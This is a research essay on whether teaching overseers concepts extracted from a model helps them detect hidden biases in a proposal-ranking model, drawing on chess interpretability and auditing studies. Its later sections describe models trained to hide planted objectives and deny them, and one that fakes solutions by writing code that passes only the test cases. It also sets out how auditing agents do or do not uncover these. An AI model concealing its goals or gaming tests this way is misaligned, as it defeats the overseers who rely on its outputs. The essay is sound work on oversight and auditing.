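Suppose overseers learn concepts that let them predict 92% of a model's choices. The choices they get wrong may have something in common. Imagine that 30 of 1,000 pairs include a proposal to repeat a famous experiment, and that the model always ranks this proposal lower. If the overseers predict 92% of the other 970 choices and merely guess on these 30, their overall accuracy is

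$$\frac{0.92 \times 970 + 0.5 \times 30}{1000} \approx 90.7\%$$

The model is completely biased against replications, but missing this costs the overseers little more than one percentage point.

The chess procedure could easily miss such a preference. Schut and colleagues say they found only a subset of the possible concepts, and their teachability filter alone removed 97.6% of the candidates. That filter is sensible for teaching, but a preference too intricate to learn from examples can still determine who gets funded.

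The teachability filter can also remove simple preferences, because it requires a student whose choices differ from the teacher's. If a research-value model learned early in training to score long abstracts higher, only a very early version would lack that preference, and that version might be too weak in other ways to be a useful student. The novelty filter creates a different problem, because it keeps concepts that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, and many objectionable preferences are common among humans. An equivalent filter for research would probably discard a preference for famous universities.

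Without filters, there are too many features for a person to review. Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to interpret their autoencoder's features by hand. Even at one minute each, just reading GPT-4o's descriptions of all 65,536 features in the larger model would take about 1,090 hours, or more than six months of full-time work.

A practical compromise would be to rank features by their effect on the scores, whether or not a student can learn them, and to look closely at the choices the known concepts fail to predict. In the example above, the overseers mispredict about 93 choices, of which about 15 involve replications. Someone who read 40 of these pairs at random would expect to see six or seven replications, but only about one if she drew the 40 pairs from the whole set. Six or seven might be enough for her to notice the pattern.

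### Agreement as a flawed measure

Scoring the grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero was reasonable because AlphaZero is usually right about chess. But part of an overseer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and agreement with the model can be a misleading measure of how well someone does that.

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of proposals. It picks the better proposal in 80 pairs and a weaker one on a fashionable topic in the other 20. An untaught overseer picks the better proposal 60% of the time. An imitator has learned all the model's preferences, including the one for fashionable topics, and picks the same proposal as the model 90% of the time. A critic has learned the model's sound concepts but ignores whether a topic is fashionable, and picks the better proposal 90% of the time. Each rate is the same in both groups.

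| Overseer | Agrees with the model | Picks the better proposal | Catches the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 56% | 60% | 12 of 20 |
| Imitator | 90% | 74% | 2 of 20 |
| Critic | 74% | 90% | 18 of 20 |

The imitator is the best student if we judge by agreement with the model. She also picks better proposals than the untaught overseer, so the teaching has made her better at the task. But it has made her much worse at oversight, because she now makes the same mistakes as the model.

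To tell the imitator from the critic, researchers need a way to judge which proposal is better without relying on the model. If they can't try both proposals, they would have to use a few completed projects or mistakes deliberately planted in the model.

### Predictors and reasons

Suppose researchers extract a direction in a model's activations along which proposals on fashionable topics rank high. Changing the activations along this direction changes the scores the model gives to proposals, and overseers learn to recognise the concept. It also predicts citations, because a crowded field has more people to cite each paper. But fashion can predict citations without making a study better, so it doesn't follow that fashion is a reason to fund one.

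More experiments on the network can show that fashion raises the score, and citation data can show that papers on fashionable topics get cited more, but the overseer still has to decide whether she wants citations gained this way. She might accept the preference for fashionable topics to some extent, because they sometimes become fashionable for good reasons.

Chess players don't face this kind of decision, because every plan aims for the best possible result. Researchers could therefore call Leela's preference for safe moves a fault when it overrode a winning sacrifice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value head rated the correct move above the one the network chose, and that 45.6% of the puzzles end in checkmate.

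People who fund research have different aims. A patients' group may want a treatment for insomnia within five years, while a memory researcher wants to know which theory of sleep is right. If a model ranks tests of theories above trials of treatments, the patients' group will see a bias and the memory researcher will see good judgement, even though both may understand the concept perfectly. A panel that checks a model for unwanted preferences should therefore include people with different aims.

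He and colleagues left much of this judgement to language models. From 50 pairs of chatbot answers, their system identified six preferences that looked unrelated to quality, and GPT-5.5 helped to filter the candidates. One was for answers that seem credible because they give precise ranges of uncertainty. Such ranges may be decoration in a chatbot's answer but a sign of careful work in a research proposal, so someone who knows the field has to decide which they are.

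### Explanations and wrong advice

The grandmasters were also unusually good students, ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues suggest that other people may need a different kind of teaching. A funding panel would include experts, but few would be experts on every proposal. Experts can also disagree about explanations. When two titled players judged the same pair of chess explanations in Press and Golubev's study, they chose the same one only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

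Studies of AI advice on other tasks are the closest evidence on whether ordinary overseers would reject a model's bad recommendations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave them advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw written explanations, and some saw the system's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details.

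| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people's decisions more accurate but showed no sign of helping them recognise wrong advice. People followed the advice more often, and the advice was usually right. Separate verdicts had a similar effect and also made people significantly less likely to reject wrong advice. Even the participants who saw both explanations and separate verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, and they would have done better by always following the AI.

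Whether such help improves decisions depends on how often the advice is right. If $q$ is the share of correct advice, and people follow correct advice $a$ percentage points more often and wrong advice $b$ points more often, their accuracy changes by

$$qa - (1-q)b$$

For the separate verdicts, $a$ is 4.9 and $b$ is 6.1. When 75% of the advice is correct, accuracy rises by about 2.2 points. If the effects stayed the same but only 40% of the advice were correct, accuracy would fall by about 1.7 points. The break-even point is about 55% correct advice. A research-value model could be accurate overall but fall below 55% on the pairs where a bias decides the outcome, which are the pairs an overseer most needs to catch.

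The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without experience of AI who were given text explanations abandoned their first choice for a wrong AI suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced participants. Experienced participants did so more often with bar charts than with text, at 59.0%.

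Some explanations help people spot errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite another in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. They also cite evidence that people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can check a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. An overseer can read a proposal to check the claim "these two theories predict opposite results", but she has little way to check "this proposal scores high on feature 31".

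These studies are only indirect evidence about taught concepts, because an explanation of a car's price justifies a single judgement, whereas an overseer who has learned a general concept can notice when the model applies it badly. But she might also find the model more convincing because she recognises its reasons.

### Searching for planted preferences

Researchers can test oversight more directly by planting a preference in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

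The model in that experiment had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and was then trained further to hide this. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a later search of the same model for words that fine-tuning had made more likely. The search found several of the individual biases and also revealed what they had in common, because "AI" was among the highest-ranked words.

People can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents as investigators. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. After investigating a model, an agent made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

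Agents that could only chat with the target model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used another language model to write many texts for the target model to continue, and the agent looked for clues in the continuations.

Tools that used activations did less well overall, though they helped with some models. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Agents discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with features from a sparse autoencoder, but two tools that didn't use activations each succeeded in 15 of 16. On models trained most strongly not to confess, agents with activation-based tools did slightly worse on average than agents that only chatted.

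The agents didn't always recognise the right evidence when a tool produced it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour. Another tool steered the models towards honesty and reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

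An overseer could make similar mistakes. She might learn to recognise a feature without realising that it revealed a bias, or suspect a bias that wasn't there. But the agents used a fairly small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and an expert in the subject might interpret the same clues better. On the other hand, the comparison could be too optimistic, since Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

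### Testing whether partial explanations help

An overseer can find a flaw in a model without understanding the whole model. For example, if she learns that the model penalises replications, she can correct for that even if she can't explain most of its other choices.

He and colleagues provide some evidence that incomplete explanations can be useful in this way. They wrote suspected biases into answers that people had rejected, then trained reward models to prefer the better answers anyway. This raised one model's score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the biases added only about 2.5 points. Knowing them helped more on a second test of bias, where the score rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

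To test whether concepts help human overseers, researchers could plant different biases in several research-value models and leave others unchanged. For example, they could change the labels in a tenth of one model's training pairs so that proposals using a certain fashionable method always win. A separate team that didn't know the biases would then extract concepts from every model and prepare the lessons.

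The researchers would randomly assign overseers to three groups. One would study the extracted concepts, another would spend the same time on ordinary pairs of proposals, and the third would submit its own proposals to the model and see how it scored them. The third group is important because the most successful tools in *AuditBench* didn't use activations. If people could find the bias just as easily by testing proposals, there would be little reason to extract concepts for this purpose.

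Each overseer would then describe any bias she found. The scoring should be strict, as in *Distill to Detect* (2026), where an investigator looking for a planted preference for owls gets no credit for reporting that the model seems to like animals. Reports of bias in the unchanged models would show how often overseers raise false alarms, although those models may have real biases that nobody planted.

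The overseers would also review a new set of the model's recommendations. Those who had studied the concepts should reject more of the recommendations caused by the bias than those who had studied ordinary pairs, but no more of the sound ones. If 50% of the concept group and 20% of the other group could name the bias, a study with about 36 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

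Some of the planted biases should be ones the chess filters would probably discard, such as a preference for long abstracts or a bias spread across hundreds of small associations. If overseers found only the biases that passed the filters, the lessons could make them more confident in a model that had other biases they had never seen.
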